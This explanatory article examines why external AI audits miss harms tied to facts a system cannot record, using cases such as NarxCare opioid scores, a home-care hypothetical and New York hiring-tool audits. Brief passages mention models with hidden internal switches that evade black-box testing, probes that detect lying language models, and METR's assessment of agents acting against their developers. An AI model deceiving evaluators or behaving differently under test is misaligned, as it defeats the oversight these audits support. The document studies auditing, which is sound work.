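# Why external audits miss failures involving variables the audited system cannot represent

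## What external audits examine and what an unrepresented variable is

In an external audit of an AI system, people outside the organisation that built or runs it evaluate the system against a stated claim or standard. Auditors often feed the system inputs and study its outputs. Some failures are hard to find this way because they depend on a fact about a person or situation that the system cannot record.

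Two patients can have the same prescription history, with a steady supply of controlled drugs from several prescribers and pharmacies. One is collecting pills from doctor after doctor. The other has a painful illness and two sick dogs, whose medicines are recorded in the database under her name. Software that computes an overdose-risk score from that history gives both patients the same high score, and both may lose their painkillers.

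The dog owner is a real person, whom the journalist Maia Szalavitz calls Kathryn in a 2021 Wired report kept on file by the AI Incident Database. A hospital stopped Kathryn's opioids, and her gynaecologist then dropped her during treatment for endometriosis, because of a high score from NarxCare, a product that rates patients for prescribers. In a later piece in the AI Incident Database, Szalavitz wrote only that the score "seems to have been elevated" by the dogs' prescriptions. Kathryn also took a benzodiazepine, which adds to the risk of overdose when taken with opioids, so the dogs may not explain everything. Outsiders cannot determine the cause because the vendor, Bamboo Health, did not share its formula, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*.

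### What an audit is and what auditors can reach

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specific claim, within an agreed scope and by agreed criteria. The evidence can include test results, logs, documents and deployment records.

Companies commission many audits themselves, either by choice or because a law requires it. Academics, journalists and civil society groups carry out others uninvited. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "external" for uninvited audits and calls a hired auditor "internal", even one from another firm. Legislators and the White House use "external" or "independent" for hired firms too. That wider sense suits the problem of missing variables better, because hired auditors can also be unaware of a variable the system cannot represent. Being hired does affect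 an auditor's access to information, however. Uninvited auditors choose their own questions but, according to *AI auditing*, struggle to obtain the information that a thorough investigation needs.

Birhane and colleagues also break the work into steps. The auditor decides which harms to look for, sets a standard, measures, and publishes. For missing variables, the choice of harms matters most, because the later measurements leave out any fact that nobody thought of at that step.

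*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the usual terms for auditors' access. With black-box access, auditors can only send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets auditors examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its intermediate computations, and retrain it to look for dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

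Casper and colleagues show that white-box access exposes failures that ordinary test sets miss. Such access helps less when the model lacks a variable. An auditor with NarxCare's complete formula would learn that it counts prescribers, and might notice from the list of inputs what is missing. The formula would still not show that one patient's extra prescriber was a vet. The auditor would have to learn that from the patient, the pharmacy or the complaints desk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most capable general-purpose systems, includes sources of this kind in its long list of things an auditor might request: staff interviews, system logs, user reports and complaints. Records of what later happened to people belong on the list as well.

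Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people more important than access to documents. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

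In practice, external researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may see everything technical, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). It adds that researchers and users often observe real-world behaviour that controlled tests miss. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access to match the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels increase model access and information together, but an auditor looking for missing variables would accept less model access in exchange for more information.

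Most audit measurements use one of three methods. Auditors compute disaggregated metrics, which are figures such as accuracy or selection rate calculated separately for each group. They run counterfactual tests, in which they change one input, hold the rest fixed and check whether the output changes. They also red-team the system by deliberately searching for inputs that make it produce bad outputs. All three methods rely on recorded inputs and on labels the auditor already has, so they cannot distinguish between two cases that match on both.

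### Five forms of unrepresented variable

X denotes the recorded inputs, meaning everything the system receives about a case. An unrepresented variable, U, is a fact that affects whether the system's output is right but that the system has no input, category or context for. An omitted-variable failure is a wrong or harmful output that only someone who knows U, or who sees its consequences, can recognise as wrong. Whether a fact counts as U depends on the system's purpose. For example, Kathryn's dogs would be irrelevant to software that tracks how many pills a pharmacy sells.

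The simplest kind of unrepresented variable is a missing input. NarxCare's overdose score, as KFF Health News describes it, draws on the number of doctors prescribing, the number of pharmacies and the dosage. None of these inputs identifies who took the pills. Kathryn's trouble could also be described as a filing error rather than a missing variable, and the difference matters to whoever has to repair the system. But an auditor who has only the score and the history can't tell which it was, because the numbers are the same either way.

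An encoding can also be too coarse. *Dosing Discrimination*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that NarxCare treats a patient's payment method and travel distance as signs of risk. Some people may pay cash to hide a purchase from their insurer. Others pay cash because they have no insurance, and travel far because no one nearby will treat them. The payment field records the same value for both groups, but an auditor who checks the list of fields will find none missing.

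Sometimes the inputs are adequate but the target is missing, so the system predicts a stand-in for what matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer that uses software to forecast how long applicants will stay in a job and treats a low forecast as a sign that they lack diligence. But people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers. Health spending is a similar stand-in for health need, because spending on people with the same illness differs where access to care is unequal. Accuracy tests help little here because the auditor usually scores the predictions against the same stand-in.

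A system may also lack the right category or hypothesis. Suppose software sorts photographs of the retina into those that show diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral and those that do not. A photograph of an eye with a tumour gets one of those two answers. Mukundan and colleagues use retinal screening as an example of well-founded measurement, which it is for the stated task, but a clinic makes a mistake if it reads "no diabetic disease" as "healthy eye". An epidemic model has the same gap if it has no term for how many infections testing detects, so that rising infection is its only explanation for rising case counts. The software of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 also had this gap, because it made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

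Language models add another kind of unrepresented variable, a fact the model could have used but was not told. A chatbot has no fixed list of fields and can take account of almost anything a user types, but users often leave relevant facts out. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put health and money questions containing no personal details to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models that year. Another model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular user whose profile it was given. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote the profiles.

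When scored without a user profile, the answers got a 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. They scored 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, so the generic rating was, if anything, slightly too low for them. For users in between, health answers scored about a point lower than the generic rating, while financial answers scored almost the same. The researchers then added one, three or five personal facts to the questions. They chose either the facts that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention, but neither choice closed the gap.

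The size of the drop may not be reliable. Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not check the judging model against human ratings on any scale. Details about debt and chronic illness may also lead the judging model to score almost any answer lower. The direction of the drop is harder to dismiss, because scores fell for all three models on both subjects.

### Three distinctions

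Whether an audit can catch a failure depends partly on who lacks the variable. In the chatbot study, the failure showed up because the evaluator knew the user's circumstances and the models did not. An auditor can also lack a variable that the system has. NarxCare takes in payment method, but an outsider without the vendor's documents may have no payment data to test with. Better access would fix that. The problem is harder when the variable is missing from both the system and the audit's data, as Kathryn's dogs would be for anyone working from the prescription database. Kathryn found the likely explanation herself, after reading online and finding other pain patients who were comparing notes about their scores.

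A missing variable may be partly recoverable through proxies, which are recorded inputs that carry some information about it. If the prescription record names each prescriber, a vet's name almost completely reveals which prescriptions were for dogs. A count of prescribers loses that information. Distance travelled is a weaker proxy for living where treatment is scarce, since many people travel for other reasons. The less U varies among people with identical recorded inputs, the more the proxy helps. If U does not vary among them at all, nothing is lost, and if it varies as much as it does in the whole population, the proxy is worthless. Even a good proxy can do harm if the system adjusts its output in the wrong direction. According to *Dosing Discrimination*, cash payment and long journeys, which might have alerted a doctor to poverty, raise the risk score.

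Finally, an omitted-variable failure is different from omitted-variable bias, a term from statistics that sounds like the same thing. Mukundan and colleagues illustrate the bias with university admissions. Let $Y$ be a student's performance at university, $X_1$ a test score and $X_2$ the quality of the student's schooling, and suppose that

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon ,$$

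where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the other two. An analyst with no data on schooling fits a line to test scores alone and gets a slope $b_1$, which is off by

$$b_1 - \beta_1 = \beta_2 \, \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)} .$$

That gap is omitted-variable bias. If good schools raise both test scores and later performance, the slope on test scores includes some of the schools' effect on performance. The error is in how someone interprets the coefficient.

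An omitted-variable failure is a wrong prediction for a particular student. Leaving noise aside, the fitted line misses that student's performance by $\beta_2$ times the part of the schooling that the test score does not predict. If $\rho$ is the correlation between test score and schooling and $\sigma_2$ is the standard deviation of schooling, the typical miss is $|\beta_2|\,\sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which shrinks as the correlation strengthens, while the bias grows in proportion to $\rho$. If $\beta_2$ and both standard deviations are 1, a correlation of 0 gives no bias and a typical miss of 1, while a correlation of 0.9 gives a bias of 0.9 and a typical miss of about 0.44. Checking for bias is therefore no substitute for looking for the failures, since a model with an unbiased coefficient can misjudge many students and one with a badly biased coefficient can forecast rather well.

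### Audit requirements in 2026

Governments have begun to rely on audits, although Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of the most powerful models. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. In July 2026 Illinois became a test case for audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, the fee may not depend on the result, and the company must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*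 (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires audits. California has since created a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state will also keep a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

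The nearest deadline is federal. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a December Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

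These frontier audits mostly cover a different kind of danger. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company follows the law's safety rules and, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) stresses, its own published standards for managing catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. Separate harms to individuals, each for a reason missing from the file, can affect far more than 50 people without meeting that definition. The Act also lets the public report incidents to the state, but only "critical safety incidents", which would not include a patient losing her painkillers because of her dogs' prescriptions.

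## What an auditor can and cannot learn from inputs and outputs

Even an auditor who can send a system any input, any number of times, and record every output can miss a harm of any size if the harm depends on a variable the system cannot represent. This can be proved, and it holds however skilled the auditor is.

### Two worlds with the same transcript

Let $s(X)$ be the system's output for the recorded inputs $X$. Whether that output is right for a person depends on both $X$ and $U$. Suppose the same system runs in two worlds where $X$ has the same distribution. In the harmless world the output is right for everyone, while in the harmful world it is wrong for some people because of their value of $U$.

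The auditor sends an input $x_1$, reads $s(x_1)$, uses it to choose $x_2$, and carries on until the budget runs out. The evidence is the transcript

$$T = \big(x_1, s(x_1), x_2, s(x_2), \ldots, x_n, s(x_n)\big).$$

$U$ appears nowhere in the transcript $T$, however many queries the auditor makes. The system and the supply of files are the same in the harmful world and the harmless one, so every possible transcript is equally likely in both. The auditor's verdict depends only on the transcript and perhaps some coin tosses, so each verdict is also equally likely in both. An auditor who would clear the system 95% of the time in the harmless world would also clear it 95% of the time in the harmful one.

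Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, apply this kind of argument, which statisticians have used for decades, to audits of AI agents and work out what an auditor gains by sometimes refusing to decide. Suppose that, on the evidence the two worlds share, the auditor approves the system with probability $p$, blocks it with probability $q$ and declines to decide with probability $r$. The error rate is then $p$ in the harmful world and $q$ in the harmless one. Since $p + q = 1 - r$, the larger of the two is at least $(1-r)/2$, so the auditor can rule out error in both worlds only by always declining. An auditor who declines a fifth of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds.

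Behera and Payal also simulated 272 pairs of deployments in which an agent changes an access rule, a schedule or the policy for a shared server. The two deployments in each pair had identical records before release, but only one led to later harm. Each of nine decision rules, ranging from fixed thresholds to adaptive testing, made the same choices in both deployments of every pair. The benchmark's design guaranteed this result, and the benchmark does not estimate how often real deployments come in such pairs.

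The same point holds if we treat an audit as a hypothesis test, as Cen and Alur (2024) propose in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The auditor might presume that the system complies and reject that presumption only if the evidence would be unlikely under it. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk of condemning a harmless system. If the evidence would be the same whether the system is harmless or harmful, the chance of condemning a harmful system is also 5%.

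### A home-care example

A hypothetical program sets weekly hours of home care from an assessment form. Groups A and B have 1,000 recipients each. All 2,000 people have the same answers on the form apart from the group label, and all get 30 hours a week. That is right for most of them, but one in ten in each group needs 50 hours for a reason the form cannot record. For example, they may wake up confused several times a night, while the form asks only about daytime tasks.

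An auditor who compares the groups finds an average of 30 hours in each. If "selected" means getting at least 30 hours, the impact ratio is 1.0, well above the common warning threshold of 0.8. If the auditor runs a counterfactual test by changing A to B on a file and resubmitting it, the system returns 30 hours both times.

Red-teamers would look for files that produce absurd outputs, such as five hours for someone who cannot stand up. Suppose they find none. When they test the file that these 2,000 people share, 30 hours is the right answer given the information in it. They cannot enter the night-time waking because the form has no field for it.

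So the software passes all three tests, even though 200 of the 2,000 recipients each get 20 fewer hours of care a week than they need. The shortfall totals 4,000 of the 64,000 hours that all recipients need each week.

A more accurate forecast would barely help. People with this file need 32 hours on average, so a system that estimated the average perfectly would give everyone 32. An auditor comparing predicted with actual average need would find that they match. But the 200 people would still be 18 hours short, and the other 1,800 would each get two hours they did not need.

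Suppose instead that the hidden need affects 16% of group A and 4% of group B, which is 160 people in A and 40 in B. The total is still 200, the software still gives everyone 30 hours, and every test described above returns the same result. But group A is now short 3,200 hours a week, and group B is short 800.

### What outcomes add

An auditor who also knows what happened to people is more likely to detect the failure. Let $Y$ record whether a person was admitted to hospital during the year. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people with enough care are admitted, compared with 30% of people who are 20 hours short. With the hidden need distributed unevenly between the groups, group A would have 90 admissions and group B 60. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a hundred times.

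| World | People needing 50 hours (A / B) | Hours short per week | Tests on inputs and outputs | Hospital admissions (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden need | 0 / 0 | 0 | Pass | 50 / 50 |
| Hidden need, evenly spread | 100 / 100 | 4,000 | Pass | 75 / 75 |
| Hidden need, mostly in A | 160 / 40 | 4,000 | Pass | 90 / 60 |
| No hidden need, but A is more prone to illness | 0 / 0 | 0 | Pass | 90 / 60 |

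An auditor can use outcomes to distinguish some of these worlds, but not all. If the hidden need is evenly spread, both groups have 75 admissions, and an auditor who looks only for gaps between groups will see none. To detect the problem, they would have to know that 50 admissions is normal for people with enough care. If group A has 90 admissions and the other group has 60, the auditor will see a gap, but the same gap could appear if everyone had enough care and group A had more illness. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone is short of hours.

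The general problem is easiest to see in a model that Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use for prediction tasks. They write the outcome as $Y = f(X, U) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero. With enough records of $X$ and $Y$, an auditor can learn the average outcome for each kind of file, $E[Y \mid X]$. What remains for each person is

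$$Y - E[Y \mid X] = \big( f(X,U) - E[f(X,U) \mid X] \big) + \varepsilon .$$

The auditor observes the left-hand side. The right-hand side adds the effect of $U$ to the noise, and the auditor cannot tell from $X$ and $Y$ alone how much each contributes. This matters because a better form could capture $U$, but nobody can reduce the noise.

*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a small example of how a missing variable can look like randomness. Three recorded inputs and one hidden variable are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $U = 0$, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 1. When $U = 1$, the same rule applies to $X_1$ and $X_3$. Half the time $X_2$ and $X_3$ are equal, so $U$ makes no difference and a good model is always right. When they differ, the model is right only half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 75%, and more data on the recorded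 inputs will not raise it. An auditor could easily conclude that a quarter of the outcomes are random, although someone who also knew $U$ could predict every outcome.

To separate $U$ from noise, the auditor needs another variable that depends on $U$. In the home-care example, this could be the number of night-time calls to the agency. If, among recipients with identical files, those who call more often also go into hospital more often, the form omits something relevant to hospital admission. Alur and colleagues use the decisions of human experts as this variable.

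Records from before a new treatment was available can also help, because decisions about who gets it cannot have affected those outcomes. In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use such records to estimate patients' risk, then calculate upper and lower limits on how often high-risk patients later got treated. For Paxlovid, a Covid drug, they found a racial gap in treatment that hidden factors as strong as the important recorded ones could not explain.

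Some ambiguity remains even when the auditor has the inputs, outputs, group labels and outcomes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a fairness measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) recounts that they constructed two scenarios that most people would judge differently but whose data look exactly alike, even when the other features are included. To tell the scenarios apart, an auditor must know how the data came about.

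Auditing with outcome data can also be slow. Behera and Payal tested a monitor that collects fresh outcomes for each group and approves an update only once every group's harm rate is clearly below a threshold. With 20,000 observations, it gave the right answer on their 272 pairs. They then varied how far the harm rate was from a 15% threshold, how rare the affected group was, and whether half the outcomes were missing. The monitor reliably separated safe from harmful deployments within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 combinations. It also needs a list of groups fixed in advance, and that list would not include "people who wake up confused at night". In many settings, labels are also selective, meaning that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision from the system.

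### When the argument fails

The argument applies only if people with the same recorded inputs differ in $U$ and the auditor has no other source of information about $U$. Often one of these conditions does not hold.

The recorded inputs may contain good proxies for what the form leaves out. If the form asks about falls at night and nearly everyone who wakes up confused has had one, the software can give those people more hours, and an auditor can check whether it does by submitting files with and without such falls. A query-only audit then works almost as well as if the form had asked about waking up confused.

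Auditors also use proxies when their data lack a variable. US law bars lenders from asking applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in a case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that proxies generally give only a range for the size of a disparity, and that stronger proxies narrow the range.

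Suppose half the residents of a postcode belong to group A and a lender rejects 20% of all applicants there. If applicants have the same group mix as residents, the rejection rate for group A could be anything from zero, if every rejected applicant belonged to another group, to 40%, if they all belonged to A. If 90% of residents belong to A, the range shrinks to between 11% and 22%. An auditor who reports a single figure when the range is as wide as in the first case is relying on an assumption, even if the report doesn't state it.

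Rich inputs, such as free text, also weaken the argument. A nurse can write "wakes confused, four times a night" in a note even if the form has no box for it. *Clinical Notes and Care Coordination Calls as Important Predictors of Emergency Care* (Evans, 2023) analysed 86,866 episodes of home care at an agency in the north-eastern United States, starting from nearly 200 variables that included illnesses, medicines and ability to manage daily tasks. In a preliminary analysis, the strongest predictors of a hospital or emergency visit were the share of clinicians' notes that raised concerns and frequent calls to the patient's family. *Identification of risk factors for the onset of delirium associated with COVID-19* found that nurses' free text contained warning signs, such as changes in toileting and more frequent nurse calls, that were missing from the structured fields of the health record.

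If a system reads such notes, an auditor can add the sentence about waking to a file and see whether the hours go up. But the auditor has to think of adding that sentence, and the system can use it for a real patient only if someone has written it down. Notes expressing worry may also come late, when the patient is already getting worse. Kempermann and colleagues found that even with chatbots, adding personal facts to the question did not close the gap in safety ratings.

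An auditor may also have an independent source of information about $U$, as the judging model in that study did. A home-care auditor could get one by visiting recipients. If one recipient in ten has the hidden need, 30 visits to randomly chosen recipients will reach at least one of them with a probability of $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%. The visitor would still have to ask about the nights to discover the need, but no number of queries to the system could reveal it.

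### The dispute over access

Auditors and companies have argued mostly about how much of the model an auditor should be allowed to examine, which is a different question. Casper and colleagues make five complaints about black-box audits. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they rely on rules of thumb to choose which ones to test. They cannot examine a system's components separately. A system can pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable. Finding a fault through a black-box audit also offers little help in repairing it.

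Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She thinks an audit should establish whether a system is harming the people it affects. She leaves finding the fault to engineers, and thinks an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She considers most explanations of algorithms nonsense, and does not care how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests. As for rules of thumb, she uses all the historical data she can get to find out "how actual people were actually treated".

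The main remedy that Casper and colleagues propose does not help with missing variables, though they are right about a large class of other failures. In the two-worlds argument, an auditor who had tried every possible input would know $s$ completely and still be unable to tell the harmful world from the harmless one. The weights would show only how the system computes $s$ and, like NarxCare's formula, could not supply the missing fact. However, if a model has inferred $U$ from proxies, its internal computations may show that it has, which would be worth knowing.

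White-box access is much more useful when the hidden variable is inside the model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models with an internal switch that test inputs rarely trigger but real inputs often do. If one random test input in 10,000 flips the switch, an auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. The auditor can get around this by examining the model's internals, and running enough queries will usually find the switch too, but neither method can find a fact that never enters the model.

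O'Neil's position fits the problem better, partly because her audits are not really black-box. They use records of how a system treated real people, which go beyond queries and outputs. How much these records help depends on what they contain. If a home-care agency's records hold only files and hours, O'Neil would find 30 hours for everyone. If they also hold hospital admissions, she would find 90 admissions in one group and 60 in the other.

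People with an unrecorded need are not identified as a group in anyone's data, so the software can pass tests that compare known groups while these people go without care. The 90 and 60 admissions in the table above could also occur whether or not the software leaves people short of care, so an auditor has to know something about the cause before concluding that the software is doing harm.

Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and full access to the development process often unnecessary. They say black-box audits miss the developers' intentions, whether the developers followed good practice, and the information someone might need for legal redress. Facts about the people affected belong on that list too.

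To find missing variables, an auditor would benefit most from access to records outside the model, such as the logs and complaints that Brundage and colleagues list. Training data might also contain outcomes, though the same paper reports that outsiders have highly limited access to it. Other useful records, such as a hospital's admission records, may not belong to the company under audit.

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, recommends matching access to the scope of the audit and the behaviour in question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. That access was sensible because METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act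 against their developers' wishes. In September, a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, as The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Even if evaluators got all the access to the models they wanted, they could still have no way to hear from patients.

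### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far access, data and compute can make up for one another. For three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the size of the probe.

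For the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps to serve as targets. Among the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting more of them.

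The results were different when the probes had to detect a developer who cheated by sometimes answering a query with the classifier's response to another input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they had, because a yes or no doesn't show which input produced it. Probes did better only when they had access to the raw score behind the prediction and the layers inside the classifier.

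The lie-detection tests targeted four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and further layers added almost nothing. More transcripts partly made up for missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. But even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training, down from 0.99.

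None of these audit goals depended on facts about the people a system affects. The fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and cheating is a mismatch between a query and a response. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise got right. Identifying lies requires knowing which statements are true, but the researchers already had those labels.

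The exchange rates between resources therefore do not apply to missing variables. In the home-care example, the fairness gap as Goyal and colleagues define it is exactly zero, and more queries would only confirm that. "Data" in their study means more queries or more transcripts of the model's replies. If a company offered an auditor a million extra queries in place of hospital records, the auditor would learn nothing from them about the 200 people short of care. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding deployment logs and internal documents to the resources in future studies, and a home-care agency's logs might include the night-time calls.

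## Comparing results across groups

Most fairness audits rely on disaggregated metrics, such as selection rates by sex, race or age. These can reveal a failure only if it affects some of the chosen groups more than others, so what an audit can find depends heavily on which groups the auditor picks.

### Calculating an impact ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job. A screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

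US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and courts do not treat it as the legal test for discrimination. A low ratio can also arise by chance, so careful auditors add a significance test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the following statistic is at least 1.96:

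$$z = \frac{s_{1} - s_{2}}{\sqrt{\hat p (1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} .$$

Here $s_1$ is the selection rate of the most selected group, $s_2$ is the rate of the group of interest, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty.

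Suppose the tool in the example had advanced only 38 women. The impact ratio would be 0.76, but $z$ would be about 1.7, so the auditor could not rule out chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, $z$ would be about 5.4.

An auditor who knows what happened to people afterwards can compare error rates in the same way. The audit firm Eticas did this for Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that among patients aged 18 to 39, the warnings were right for 67.9% of the men flagged and 39.3% of the women. The differences were smaller before the auditors combined sex with age. Hiring audits can usually compare only selection rates, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

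### How a failure disappears into an average

Suppose a screening tool rejects every applicant with a recent two-year gap in their work history and advances half of the rest. The application form has no space to explain the gap. Suppose also that everyone with a gap spent it nursing a relative and would do the job as well as anyone else. If 10% of men and 10% of women have such a gap, the tool advances 45% of each group, so the impact ratio is exactly 1 even though the tool rejects every carer for no good reason.

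If carers make up a share $\pi_m$ of the men and $\pi_w$ of the women, the selection rates are $0.5(1-\pi_m)$ and $0.5(1-\pi_w)$. When women are the less selected group, their impact ratio is

$$\frac{1-\pi_w}{1-\pi_m} .$$

If 10% of men are in this position, the ratio drops below 0.8 only when more than 28% of women are. If 25% of women were, they would be two and a half times as likely as men to lose their chance this way, and the tool would still pass.

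The form shows the gap, so an auditor could treat people with gaps as a separate group and would find that the tool advances none of them. But that might look like an employer's policy working as intended, because the records do not show how anyone spent the two years. In the home-care example, auditors lacked even this clue because the files of people with and without the hidden need matched in every field.

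Auditors cannot solve the problem by testing every possible group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain very few people. Even if every group were large enough and the system treated everyone alike, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would flag about 50 groups. In practice, auditors use a short list of groups, usually taken from discrimination law.

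### New York's published audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires group comparisons for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an independent auditor has had to test each tool every year, and employers have had to publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tool. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require results by age, disability or pregnancy. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

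Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers' cut-offs may be nowhere near the median. A different cut-off can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same median, but one group's standard deviation is 10 points and the other's is 8. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 20 points above the median, 2.3% of the first group and 0.6% of the second get interviews, and the ratio is about 0.27.

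Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

Employers with no published audit may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Two companies using the same software can reach different answers. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not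 for New York jobs.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues think it unlikely that nearly all the tools in use met that threshold. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers might well advise against posting, since a published low ratio could help someone suing the company, while the penalty for not posting is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

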